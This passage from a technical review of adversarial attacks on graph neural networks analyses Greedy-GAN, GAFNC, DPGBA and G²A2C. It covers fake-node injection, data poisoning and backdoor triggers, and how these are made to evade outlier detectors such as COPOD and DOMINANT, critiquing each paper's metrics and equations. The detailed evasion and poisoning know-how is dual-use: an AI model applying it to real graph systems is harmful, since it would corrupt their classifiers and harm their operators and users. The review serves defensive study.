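$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_{\text{fake}}}\;\min_D\;\; J(A',X') + c\,L(D(X'),Y),$$

where $Y$ records which nodes are really fake and $L$ is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, which is high when it classifies badly. The discriminator lowers $L$ and the attacker raises it. The weight $c$ sets how much the attacker cares about realism compared with damage.

Suppose the search is choosing between two words for a fake node. Word A has an attack gradient of 0.9, but it would make the node much easier to identify, so its gradient on $L$ is −6. Word B has an attack gradient of only 0.5 and makes the node slightly more convincing, with a gradient on $L$ of +1. At $c = 0.1$ the combined scores are

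$$0.9 + 0.1(-6) = 0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + 0.1(1) = 0.6,$$

so the search adds B. At $c = 0.01$ they are 0.84 and 0.51, and it adds A. The choice switches at $c = 0.4/7 \approx 0.057$.

Greedy-GAN can also remove words and edges. It compares the largest positive gradient with the most negative one and acts on whichever has the larger magnitude. If the fake node already had word A and $c$ were 1, the scores for A and B would be −5.1 and 1.5, so the search would remove A before adding B.

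In the experiments, Wang and colleagues alternate between 100 of these greedy updates and 10 updates to the discriminator. Each greedy update changes only one edge and one word, so with 68 fake nodes, 100 updates change about one and a half words per node. The 10-to-1 ratio is therefore less of a concern than how little training the discriminator gets overall. The main test allows an average of ten edges per fake node, or about 680 on Cora. If nearly every update added an edge, the search would finish in about seven rounds, after only 70 discriminator updates.

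The form of $L$ causes another weakness. If the discriminator assigns a fake node probability $p$ of being real, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the discriminator's score is $p$. When $p$ is 0.5, the gradient is large enough to help the attacker make the node more realistic. When $p$ is 0.01, the gradient is fifty times smaller, although this is the node that most needs fixing. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different generator loss for this situation, and its gradient would be 0.99 at $p = 0.01$.

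### Results on 100 targets

For the main test, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 target nodes at random, added 2.5% fake nodes with an average of ten links each, and set $c$ to 0.1. The table gives the GCN's accuracy for each dataset and each normalisation of $\hat{A}$. For comparison, they adapted GradArgmax, an older gradient attack on edges, by giving the fake nodes random features and using the attack only to choose the links. The last two columns give the F1 score of a classifier for detecting fake nodes, so a lower value means the fake nodes are harder to detect.

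| | Clean graph | Random fake nodes | GradArgmax | Greedy | Greedy-GAN | F1, Greedy | F1, Greedy-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, row-wise | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Cora, symmetric | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Citeseer, row-wise | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Citeseer, symmetric | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

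Both attacks reduce the model's accuracy on the targets to nearly zero, while random fake nodes barely reduce it. The budget is generous, though. Cora has about 5,400 edges, so 680 more is an increase of an eighth, and on Citeseer the increase is above a sixth. An average Cora paper has four links, so if all the new edges went to the 100 targets, an average target would have about seven fake neighbours and four real ones. As with TDGIA, sparsely connected targets were the most affected. Greedy-GAN cut accuracy from 0.78 to 0.04 on nodes with at most five links and had no effect on those with more than 20.

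Wang and colleagues ran three further comparisons. The first was a targeted attack, which tried to give each node a particular wrong label, with $J$ changed to the score of that label minus the highest score of any class. The second trained the victim model for 50 epochs on the graph containing the fake nodes. The third attacked every test node at once, with 5% fake nodes and 10,000 new edges.

| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
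|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, Greedy | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Targeted success, Greedy-GAN | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy after retraining, Greedy | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy after retraining, Greedy-GAN | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on all test nodes, Greedy | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on all test nodes, Greedy-GAN | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

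Retraining hardly improves the victim model's accuracy. The accuracies are about as low as those for Nettack, an attack that alters existing nodes, which Wang and colleagues list at 0.01 to 0.07 in the same four columns. But the fake nodes in the 100-target tests have labels, and the victim apparently trains on them, an assumption that Tao and colleagues later criticised. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the 50 epochs of retraining start from fresh weights or the old ones.

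An earlier version of the paper suggests that Greedy-GAN depends heavily on the fake nodes having labels. Wang and colleagues added fake nodes equal to 20% of the real ones on Cora and varied how many of them were labelled. With 5% labelled, accuracy fell to 0.10 under Greedy and 0.12 under Greedy-GAN. With none labelled, it fell to 0.08 under Greedy but only to 0.33 under Greedy-GAN. Unlabelled fake nodes are the more realistic case for an outsider, and the discriminator weakens the attack far more here than at any other normal setting reported in either version.

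The results for the attack on all test nodes call for some caution, because the 10,000 new edges nearly triple the number in Cora. Random fake nodes alone lower accuracy in this attack to 0.34 or 0.42, depending on the normalisation. The GCN with row-wise normalisation does worse here under the two greedy attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that a new edge changes the entries of a row-normalised matrix more, while in a symmetrically normalised one its changes are smaller but affect both rows and columns. They expect the symmetric GCN to be weaker when there are few new edges, but their evidence is a gap of only 0.01 to 0.02.

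### Where the discriminator helped the attack

Greedy-GAN must satisfy an extra constraint, so one would expect it to do worse than Greedy. Of the sixteen comparisons in the two tables, it does better in six, worse in nine and the same in one.

Wang and colleagues also found this surprising. They observed that Greedy tends to get stuck, for example by repeatedly adding and removing the same edge, and that the discriminator's loss made the optimisation smoother. Greedy could get stuck this way because adding a whole edge is a big change, which can reverse the sign of the gradient. An absent edge may have a gradient of +0.4, so the search adds it. The gradient may then be −0.5, so the search removes it again.

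It is less clear how the discriminator would help break cycles. $L$ doesn't depend on $B$ or $C$, so it adds nothing to the score of any edge. It can break a cycle only indirectly, by changing which word the search picks, which then changes the edge gradients of $J$. This may well happen, but a rule against undoing a recent change would be simpler and wouldn't need a discriminator.

It is also unclear what the comparison isolates. The printed version of Greedy only adds entries, while Greedy-GAN can also remove them. The remark about adding and removing the same edge implies that the Greedy used in the experiments could do both, but if it couldn't, Greedy-GAN might have won because it could correct earlier mistakes. The wins might also be due to chance, since the tables give no error bars and some margins are small. With 100 targets, 0.01 is one node, so the lead on row-normalised Cora is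 three nodes.

### Three fake nodes

Against a single target, Wang and colleagues add only three fake nodes with about five edges each. Greedy brings accuracy down to between 0.08 and 0.11. GradArgmax nearly matches it under row-wise normalisation, at 0.10 on Cora and 0.15 on Citeseer, but leaves accuracy at about 0.55 under symmetric normalisation. In the targeted version, success ranges from 0.73 to 0.90 depending on the class the attacker wants, and averages 80% to 84% in each of the four settings. (The abstract gives 90%.)

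They did not run Greedy-GAN in this setting because the discriminator would overfit with so few fake nodes. On Cora, it would have 2,708 real examples and three fake ones, so it could reach 99.9% accuracy by classifying every node as real. If it did learn to separate them, it could do so by memorising the three fake nodes' word lists, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,433 words. It would then reward any change that moved a fake node off its memorised list, whether or not the result looked more like a real paper. The 100-target test has a milder form of the same problem, with 40 real nodes for every fake one.

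This limitation matters because an attacker with a few accounts and a single victim is a plausible threat. A possible fix is to run the attack on many targets separately and train one discriminator on all the fake nodes.

Wang and colleagues also did nothing to make fake nodes realistic when they attacked single targets on a much larger graph, a Reddit network of 232,965 posts. The model they attacked was GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples some of each node's neighbours instead of using all of them. Adding fake nodes reduced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.07, while changing existing edges reduced it only to 0.95. They attributed the difference to Reddit's continuous features, which let a fake node introduce values that the target's neighbourhood never had. A range check or a discriminator would also be most likely to catch those values.

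### The weight on realism

To test how much realism weakens the attack, Wang and colleagues raised $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000 in steps of ten on row-normalised Cora. Accuracy stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 up to $c = 10$. The attack weakened noticeably only at the top of the range, where accuracy was 0.33. They consider values above 1 to prioritise realism, and conclude that Greedy-GAN can keep its fake nodes realistic without losing effectiveness.

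I would want to see the other half of the trade-off before accepting that, because the sweep has no F1 scores: 

it shows that the attack stayed strong as $c$ rose, but not that the fake nodes became any more realistic. The only F1 score for this dataset and normalisation, 0.35, comes from the main test at $c = 0.1$.

Accuracy might barely respond to $c$ for two other reasons. The first is scale. $J$ adds up score differences over all the targets, so there is no reason to expect $c = 1$ to balance the two terms. If the code averages $L$ over all 2,776 nodes, as is common, then even at $c = 1{,}000$ each fake node's realism has a weight of only about 0.36.

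The other is that the discriminator restricts only the words, and the edges may cause most of the drop in accuracy. In the earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues started from random fake nodes and updated either the features or the edges while holding the other fixed. Changing the features had a minor effect, and changing the edges had a larger one. Their experiment on Citeseer also suggests that edges matter more. When they cut the fake nodes to 1% but gave each an average of 25 links, accuracy still fell to 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the same number of nodes with ten links each. An average Citeseer paper has about three links, so these fake nodes would be unusual, but a discriminator that ignores edges can't detect that.

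GradArgmax's results suggest that well-chosen words do matter. GradArgmax chooses edges by gradient and leaves the features random, and in the main test it reached only 0.47 to 0.61, far behind Greedy. However, the gap could instead be because GradArgmax is worse at choosing edges.

### The test for realism

The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged nodes that are fake and recall $R$ is the share of fake nodes that the classifier flags. On row-normalised Cora, F1 falls from 0.73 for Greedy to 0.35 for Greedy-GAN. If precision were 0.8 in both cases, the classifier would have caught 67% of Greedy's fake nodes and only 22% of Greedy-GAN's. On Citeseer with symmetric normalisation, F1 falls only from 0.77 to 0.65.

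Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on randomly generated nodes, so it learned to tell real papers from random lists of words. They then tested it on the nodes from the two attacks. A low score means only that Greedy-GAN's nodes don't look like the random ones, which is weaker than looking real. The classifier might even have relied on just the number of words per node, if the random nodes had too many or too few. A defender who knew about the attack could run it, train a classifier on the resulting nodes and probably detect the fakes better.

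The scores are also hard to interpret because F1 depends on the proportion of fake nodes in the test, which the paper doesn't give. A detector that flags every node as fake scores 0.67 if half the nodes are fake, but 0.05 if 68 of 2,776 are. The comparison between Greedy and Greedy-GAN is more reliable than either score, provided that both were tested on the same mix, and it favours Greedy-GAN on both datasets under both normalisations.

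To check the edges, Wang and colleagues counted connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. Clean Cora has 78 and clean Citeseer has 438. After Greedy-GAN's attack on 100 targets, Cora had 70 to 72 and Citeseer had about 420, which they describe as relatively unchanged. They consider the count a stricter test than the degree distribution, but it is easy to pass because an attacker could add thousands of edges within the largest component without changing the count.

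## Training a generator to write features and edges for data poisoning

Greedy-GAN edits its fake nodes directly, one word or edge at a time, whereas GAFNC (Generative Adversarial Fake Node Camouflaging) trains a neural network to generate the fake nodes' features and learns their edges alongside. Jiang, He and colleagues present GAFNC in *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2022). It is a poisoning attack, so the victim model trains on a graph that already contains the fake nodes. They want the fake features to follow a distribution similar to that of the real features, the new edges to be about as sparse as the original ones, and the fake nodes to make up less than 1% of the graph.

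GAFNC needs read access to the training data but not write access, although its paper describes it as needing no access. The discriminator trains on the real nodes' features, the attack loss uses their labels, and the generator needs gradients from the victim model. The paper also calls GAFNC the first poisoning attack on GNNs to use a GAN, but Wang and colleagues had already retrained a GCN on Greedy-GAN's fake nodes.

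### The three-way game

GAFNC has a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and a victim model $\Phi$, and its objective is

$$\min_{D,\,\Phi}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}.$$

The first term is the victim's classification loss, which the victim is trained to lower and the generator to raise. The second is the adversarial loss between the generator and discriminator. In the attacks described so far, the attack loss usually comes from a model with fixed weights. Here the victim keeps learning, so if the generator finds a word that misleads the current GCN, the GCN can reduce its weight on that word at the next update.

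Ideally, a poisoning attacker would choose the fake nodes that do the most damage after the victim has finished training on them. Updating the networks in turn only approximates this, because each generator update treats the victim's current weights as fixed. The paper also mentions no separate surrogate, so the reported errors seem to come from the GCN that trained alongside the generator. An outsider who can only open fake accounts couldn't take part in the victim's training. A stricter test would train a new GCN on the poisoned graph.

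The fake nodes have no labels. Jiang and colleagues leave them out of the classification loss because they can't tell at the start which labels would do the most damage. This avoids the objection that Tao and colleagues raised against injection by poisoning, since the attacker doesn't need to control how the victim assigns labels. The fake nodes can affect training only by changing the representations of labelled nodes near them.

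The discriminator is a GCN, so it can use edges, which Greedy-GAN's discriminator ignores. But averaging over neighbours also dilutes the features it should check. If a fake node has nine neighbours, its own features have a weight of only 1/10 in the first layer. A detector that takes the node's features directly as input would detect a strange list of words more easily.

The printed loss for this part is

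$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[1-\log D\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\left[\log D\right].$$

The discriminator's loss averages over real and fake nodes separately, so 20 fake nodes together carry as much weight as Cora's 2,485 real ones. The discriminator can't achieve a low loss by classifying everything as real, although it could still memorise the 20 fake nodes. The generator is trained to increase $\log D$ on its fake nodes, the objective Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for its stronger gradients.

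The discriminator's half of the loss looks like a misprint. It minimizes $\log D$ on the fake nodes, which has no lower bound, so reducing $D$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a node already identified as fake improves the loss as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01. The code presumably uses the usual term, $-\log(1-D)$, which is almost zero once the discriminator has identified a fake node.

### Binary neurons

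On Cora and Citeseer, the generator has to turn real numbers into zeros and ones. Jiang and colleagues adopt two kinds of output unit from Dong and Yang (2018), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Binary Neurons by End-to-end Backpropagation*, who used them to generate black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Let $x$ be the number that the generator computes for one word, let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid function and let $u$ be a step function that gives 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The deterministic and stochastic binary neurons are

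$$\mathrm{DBN}(x) = u(\sigma(x) - 0.5), \qquad \mathrm{SBN}(x) = u(\sigma(x) - v), \quad v \sim U[0,1].$$

At $x = 0.4$, $\sigma(x)$ is about 0.60. The deterministic neuron outputs 1. The stochastic neuron draws a random $v$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $v$ is below 0.60, which happens about 60% of the time.

Neither neuron has a useful derivative, so training uses a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the exact 0 or 1, and the backward pass treats the neuron as an ordinary sigmoid with slope $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is 0.24 at $x = 0.4$. This slope doesn't match the deterministic neuron's behavior, because its output changes only when $x$ crosses zero, and moving $x$ from 0.4 to 0.3 has no effect. The same move lowers the stochastic neuron's probability of outputting 1 from 0.599 to 0.574, and the sigmoid slope is the exact slope of its average output.

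GraphAttacker's published losses don't include a step like this. The Gumbel technique in G-NIA approximates the discrete choice in the forward pass, whereas the straight-through estimator keeps that choice exact and approximates the gradient. Because the straight-through estimator produces exact zeros and ones, the discriminator can't identify a fake paper just by finding a value such as 0.3 among its word features.

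When most features should be zero, random outputs can turn some on by accident. If $x$ were −4 for every word in Cora's vocabulary, deterministic neurons would select no words, but stochastic neurons would select about 26 at random ($1{,}433 \times \sigma(-4)$, where $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$). In the digit experiments, Dong and Yang found that stochastic neurons produced values of $\sigma(x)$ closer to 0 and 1 than deterministic neurons did. They suggest that these more extreme values prevent accidental 1s.

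They also found that the standard GAN loss led to mode collapse, while two versions based on a different distance between distributions did not. GAFNC's loss resembles the standard one and, unlike CANA's, has no term that rewards differences among the fake nodes. Its 20 fake nodes might therefore be nearly identical, but the paper doesn't test for this. Jiang and colleagues implemented both kinds of neuron but did not report separate results for each.

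### The learned edge mask

GAFNC represents edges outside the generator network, with one trainable number $S_{ij}$ for each possible edge involving a fake node. The value $m = \sigma(S_{ij})$ measures how strongly the edge is present. Edges between real nodes stay fixed. On Cora, 20 fake nodes have 49,700 possible links to real nodes. The $S_{ij}$ values are specific to one graph, so an attacker would have to learn them again for a new one.

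For the global attack, which tries to raise the error on all nodes, the generator maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} = -\sum_i y_i \log \hat{y}_i + \lambda_1 \sum m + \lambda_2 \sum h(m), \qquad h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m).$$

The first term is the victim's cross-entropy loss. The second sums the mask's entries and is meant to keep the edges sparse. The third is the entropy of each entry, which is highest at $m = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1, and is meant to make each edge clearly present or absent.

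The two regularisation terms have the wrong signs for a loss that the generator maximises. Both also appear in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which uses a mask on existing edges to identify a small subgraph that accounts for a GNN's prediction. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) gives the full GNNExplainer objective, which adds the mask's size and entropy to a loss that the method minimises. This penalises large, uncertain masks, whereas adding the terms to a maximised loss rewards such masks.

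To see what this would do to the edges, take the derivative of the two terms with respect to one entry:

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2\log\frac{1-m}{m}, \qquad \text{which is zero at} \quad m^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_1/\lambda_2}}.$$

With equal weights, $m^*$ is about 0.73. If the generator maximises these terms, every entry moves towards 0.73. Ignoring the attack term, a cut-off of 0.5 would then link every fake node to every real one, adding 49,700 edges to Cora's original 5,069. If the generator minimises the terms, entries below 0.73 fall towards 0 and entries above it rise towards 1, as a sparse mask requires. The code presumably subtracts both terms or uses negative weights. The targeted loss also adds them, which would be correct only if the generator minimised that loss, whereas it maximises the general objective.

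Even with the right signs, the entropy term may do little to help find good edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) argues that in GNNExplainer this term only makes mask values move faster towards 0 or 1, in a direction that depends on the first gradient step. If GAFNC's mask behaves the same way, many edges could be nearly settled before the generator has learned to write useful features.

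### Results with 20 fake nodes

Jiang and colleagues added 20 fake nodes to each of four graphs and attacked a two-layer GCN, averaging the results over ten splits of the data. They measured the global attack's success by the GCN's overall misclassification rate, and the targeted attack's success by how often the GCN gave nodes of one class a particular wrong label.

| | Clean error | Error, global attack | Success, targeted attack |
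|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.150 | 0.488 | 0.714 |
| Citeseer | 0.310 | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| Pubmed | 0.122 | 0.516 | 0.537 |
| Amazon | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.405 |
| Mean | 0.161 | 0.518 | 0.593 |

The headline figure in the results is "an increased ASR of 72.77%", where ASR stands for attack success rate. That is not a mean success rate, since those are about 52% and 59%. It appears to be the average of

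$$\frac{\text{success rate} - \text{clean error}}{\text{success rate}}$$

over the datasets and the two attacks. On Cora, the global attack gives $(0.488-0.150)/0.488 = 0.69$. Repeating this for all four datasets gives a mean of about 71% for the global attack and 74.5% for the targeted one, close to the paper's 71.06% and 74.49%.

This ratio is a poor measure of damage. An attack that raised the error from 1% to 4% would score 75%, higher than GAFNC on Cora. For the targeted attack, the clean error is also a poor baseline because it counts every kind of mistake. A better one would be how often the clean model already gives nodes of the attacked class the attacker's label. The paper doesn't report this or say which pairs of classes it used.

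The rise in error is easier to interpret. The global attack adds 34 percentage points on Cora, 31 on Amazon, and about 39 on both Citeseer and Pubmed, with a slightly larger rise on Pubmed. Jiang and colleagues report the highest success rate on Citeseer and attribute it to the dataset's density, but much of the difference comes from the GCN's error there, which was already high before the attack.

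The 0.44% that the paper gives as the maximum share of fake nodes is actually the mean over the four datasets. Twenty nodes are 0.80% of Cora, 0.60% of Citeseer, 0.27% of Amazon and 0.10% of Pubmed, all below the paper's own 1% limit. When Jiang and colleagues raised the share to 1% on every dataset, macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for the classes, fell to 24% on Cora, 15% on Citeseer, 41% on Pubmed and 30% on Amazon. Reaching 1% takes only about five more fake nodes on Cora, but nearly ten times the original twenty on Pubmed.

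In one example of an attack from a distance, two fake nodes placed two and three steps from a Cora paper made the GCN misclassify that paper, while it still classified the paper's immediate neighbours correctly. A two-layer GCN doesn't use the features of a node three steps away when it makes a prediction, so the more distant fake node could matter only by affecting the weights during training or by changing the degree of a node closer to the target. We can't tell from a single case how often such an attack would work.

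### Separating features from edges

The appendix defines five variants, which can be used to estimate how much the learned edges and generated features each contribute. The table gives the error under the global attack.

| Features | Edges | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.215 | 0.320 | 0.418 | 0.136 | 0.272 |
| Copied from real nodes | Random | 0.229 | 0.353 | 0.438 | 0.118 | 0.285 |
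| Generated | Random | 0.230 | 0.445 | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.344 |
| Random | Learned | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.278 | 0.406 |
| Copied from real nodes | Learned | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.186 | 0.349 |
| Generated | Learned | 0.488 | 0.697 | 0.516 | 0.369 | 0.518 |

On average, learning the edges adds 13 points when the features are random and 17 when they are generated. Generating the features adds 7 points with random edges and 11 with learned ones. Edges contribute more than features, as they did for Greedy, and each adds more when combined with the other. The balance varies between datasets. On Cora, generated features with random edges hardly improve on random features, while on Citeseer they do slightly better than random features with learned edges.

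The paper's text puts the gain from learned edges with random features at 21.64%, while the table gives 13 points. It puts the gain from generated features with random edges at 13.1%, while the table gives 7 points. Learned edges give the larger gain in both, but the table is the safer source because readers can recompute the gaps from it.

In the first Pubmed row, adding twenty nodes with random features and random links raises the error from 0.122 to 0.418, three quarters of GAFNC's total effect. An average Pubmed paper has about 4.5 links. If the fake nodes had the same number, their 90 links would reach at most about 500 papers within two steps, or 2.5% of the graph, which is far too few to explain 30 points of extra error directly. Either the fake nodes had many more links than a normal paper, or some extreme feature values disrupted the GCN's training. The paper doesn't report how many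 edges any version added, so its requirement that the new edges be sparse remains untested.

The variants with copied features are a useful benchmark for realism. Each fake node has the features of a real paper or product, so a detector that uses features alone cannot flag it more often than real nodes. With learned edges, these copies reach a mean error of 0.349, 17 points below GAFNC. That gap is what the attack gains from features that differ from real examples, and any detector that flags GAFNC's nodes more often than real ones reduces the gap. An attacker could probably also narrow it by optimising which nodes to copy, since Jiang and colleagues only sampled them from the graph.

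They also varied the amount of training data and found that copied nodes sometimes improved the GCN's accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, an effect they compare to adversarial training as a defence. GAFNC lowered accuracy throughout the range, from 20% to 80% of the data.

No variant keeps the trained generator but removes the discriminator. The 11-point gain from generated features could come entirely from optimising them against the victim, and the discriminator might even reduce it. Without this comparison, we can't tell how adversarial training affects the attack's effectiveness or how much realism it adds.

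### The COPOD test

To test how realistic the fake nodes were, Jiang and colleagues ran COPOD, a general-purpose outlier detector, on them. It flagged all the nodes with random features but only 12% of the nodes that GAFNC generated.

GAFNC's nodes are clearly harder to detect than random ones, but random nodes are a weak baseline. The 12% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of real nodes COPOD flagged. If it flagged 10% of them, it would barely distinguish GAFNC's nodes from real ones, but if it flagged 1%, GAFNC's nodes would be twelve times as likely to be flagged. Twelve per cent of 20 nodes is 2.4, so the figure must be an average over runs or datasets, or come from a different number of nodes. Jiang and colleagues don't say which, and they don't report the GCN's error after removing the flagged nodes.

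### Backdoor triggers made of fake nodes

GAFNC's global attack is designed to damage a model's predictions in general, which the model's owner may notice. A backdoor attack leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. The attacker attaches a trigger to some training nodes and gives them a target label, so that the model learns to associate the two. The attacker can later attach a trigger to any new node to make the model predict that label. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2020) introduced such attacks for GNNs that classify whole graphs, using a fixed subgraph as the trigger.

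For node classification, a trigger can be a few fake nodes with generated features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that existing generators produce triggers far outside the range of real data. The victim model learns an extreme pattern more easily than an ordinary one, so an unconstrained generator will produce extreme triggers. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) describes a similar result, in which attacks were notably more successful when the triggers differed from normal subgraphs.

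An earlier attack, UGBA, requires a high cosine similarity between trigger and target features to make its triggers imperceptible. But cosine similarity does not depend on magnitude, so a target with features (1, 2) and a trigger with features (50, 100) have a similarity of 1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that UGBA can therefore satisfy this constraint with very large feature values.

Their own attack is DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack). Its generator takes the features of the node under attack and produces three trigger nodes with their features and the edges among them. It rounds these edges in the forward pass and uses their continuous values for the gradient, as GAFNC's neurons do for features. A second network, a GCN, learns to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones. The generator minimises

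$$\mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_E.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_T$ is low when a surrogate GCN gives triggered nodes the target label, with more weight on nodes that are harder to attack. A node with a probability of 0.1 for the target label counts 2.2 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the GAN objective. $\mathcal{L}_E$ makes the surrogate's representations of triggered nodes similar to one another and to those of the target class, to help the victim model learn a trigger that no longer stands out.

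Zhang, Lin and colleagues train the discriminator only on typical real nodes, because real datasets contain outliers and a generator could fool the discriminator by imitating them. To select these nodes, they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, and keep only those with a reconstruction error below a threshold close to the average. The discriminator gets 20 updates for each generator update, a much higher ratio than Greedy-GAN's.

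### Triggers before and after filtering

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the attacks with and without DOMINANT, an outlier detector also based on reconstruction error. The defender removes the 3% of nodes with the highest errors before training the victim and applies the same threshold to the triggers at test time. The table gives the percentage of triggered test nodes that receive the target label without and with this filter, averaged over three GNN architectures. GTA optimises its triggers only for attack success, and SBA-Gen draws random features from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real features.

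| | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 45.3 → 44.1 | 91.6 → 0 | 95.1 → 0 | 96.7 → 93.9 |
| Pubmed | 34.4 → 33.5 | 88.1 → 0 | 92.5 → 0 | 92.6 → 91.8 |
| Flickr (images) | 0 → 0 | 88.6 → 0 | 94.9 → 0 | 96.4 → 94.8 |
| OGB-arxiv (papers) | 43.4 → 42.3 | 92.5 → 0 | 98.2 → 0 | 95.1 → 92.4 |

The filter completely disables GTA and UGBA but barely affects DPGBA, and accuracy on nodes without triggers stays close to that of a clean model. The filter could have removed every trigger in the training graph. On Cora, the attack uses 30 trigger nodes, three for each of the 10 poisoned nodes, while 3% of the training graph is about 66 nodes.

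The evidence is also stronger than GAFNC's because the attack works on models other than its GCN surrogate. Success after filtering stays above 90% on all the separately trained victims, which include GraphSAGE and a graph attention network. But the paper doesn't report how often the same test nodes would receive the target label without a trigger. This matters most for SBA-Gen on Pubmed, where there are only three classes and the 34% success rate may be little higher than the rate without a trigger.

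Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran the comparison that GAFNC lacks, setting $\alpha$ to zero to remove the discriminator while keeping the rest of the method. On Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, this version did about as well as the full attack when there was no filter, but the filter removed almost all its triggers. On Flickr, raising $\alpha$ made the attack less successful without a filter, but they recommend a value of at least 1 when the defender uses one. These results are good evidence that the realism term gets DPGBA past the filter.

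The experiment doesn't show that the realism term has to be adversarial, because the alternative it tested had no realism constraint. Limiting the size of the features, or penalising the autoencoder's reconstruction error, would be simpler and might also defeat the filter. The choice of real nodes also favours DPGBA in the main test, because the method selects them with the same kind of detector that the defender uses. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried five other graph outlier detectors with a GCN as the victim, and the attack's success rate never fell below 90.9%.

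DPGBA may leave other traces. In the paper's equations, the generator's features come from a linear layer with no rounding, although Cora's real features are zeros and ones. If the code does the same, checking for fractional values would expose every trigger on Cora. The triggers' reconstruction errors also cluster near the average for real nodes, so no single trigger looks unusual by that measure, but a group of nodes all that close to the average might.

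The attacker also has to give the poisoned training nodes a false label, which realistic features don't hide. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) considers a defender who tries to identify the target label, the poisoned nodes and their triggers from the training graph, then trains a classifier with a penalty for predicting that label on the suspected nodes. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) avoids false labels in an attack on graph classification by putting triggers only in graphs that already belong to the target class. It trains the triggers against discriminators for structure and features.

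## Training the generator from the victim's answers alone

Greedy-GAN and GAFNC take their attack gradients from the victim model, and CANA and DPGBA take theirs from a surrogate. An attacker who can only query the victim gets class probabilities but no gradient, because computing one requires the victim's weights. The attacker can test changes to a fake node one at a time, but this is slow. On Cora, testing every word of a single fake node takes 1,433 queries, and once the attacker changes one word, the results for the others are out of date. A surrogate avoids these queries, but the fake nodes it produces may not transfer to the victim.

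### Actor and critic

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a generator with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$, such as adding a certain edge, and let $R(a)$ be the reward that follows. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right].$$

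The reward enters the gradient only as a number, and the attacker differentiates only their own network. The method therefore works even though the victim's weights are hidden and an edge can only be present or absent. However, the gradient estimates are noisy, because one reward for a whole fake node doesn't show which of its words or edges helped.

Actor-critic methods reduce this noise with a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward. The actor chooses actions and learns from the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the predicted one. Suppose a fake node lowers the victim's probability for its original label from 0.8 to 0.5. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69, so the reward is 0.47. If the critic predicted 0.30, the advantage is 0.17 and training makes the action more likely. If it predicted 0.60, the advantage is −0.13 and training makes the action less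 likely, even though it did some damage.

### G²A2C

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in G²A2C, an evasion attack with no surrogate and no discriminator. The attacker knows the graph and its features and can query the victim. An earlier paper, *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), presented GA2C, a version for binary features.

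The node generator runs a two-layer GCN over the target's neighbourhood and turns the result into features. For binary data, it adds Gumbel noise, rounds to 0 or 1, and uses a straight-through gradient, as GAFNC does. For continuous data, it draws from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. The edge sampler then scores each candidate node using its representation and the new features, and draws one edge at random according to those scores. It adds 1 to the score of each of the target's neighbours, which multiplies their odds by about 2.7. In GA2C, removing this bonus hardly changed the results but lengthened training.

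The attacker queries the victim after each new edge. The reward is the rise in the victim's loss, with a bonus if the predicted label changes. Ju and colleagues measure the loss against the victim's original prediction, so the attacker needs no true labels. But if the original prediction was wrong, the attack may earn the bonus by correcting it.

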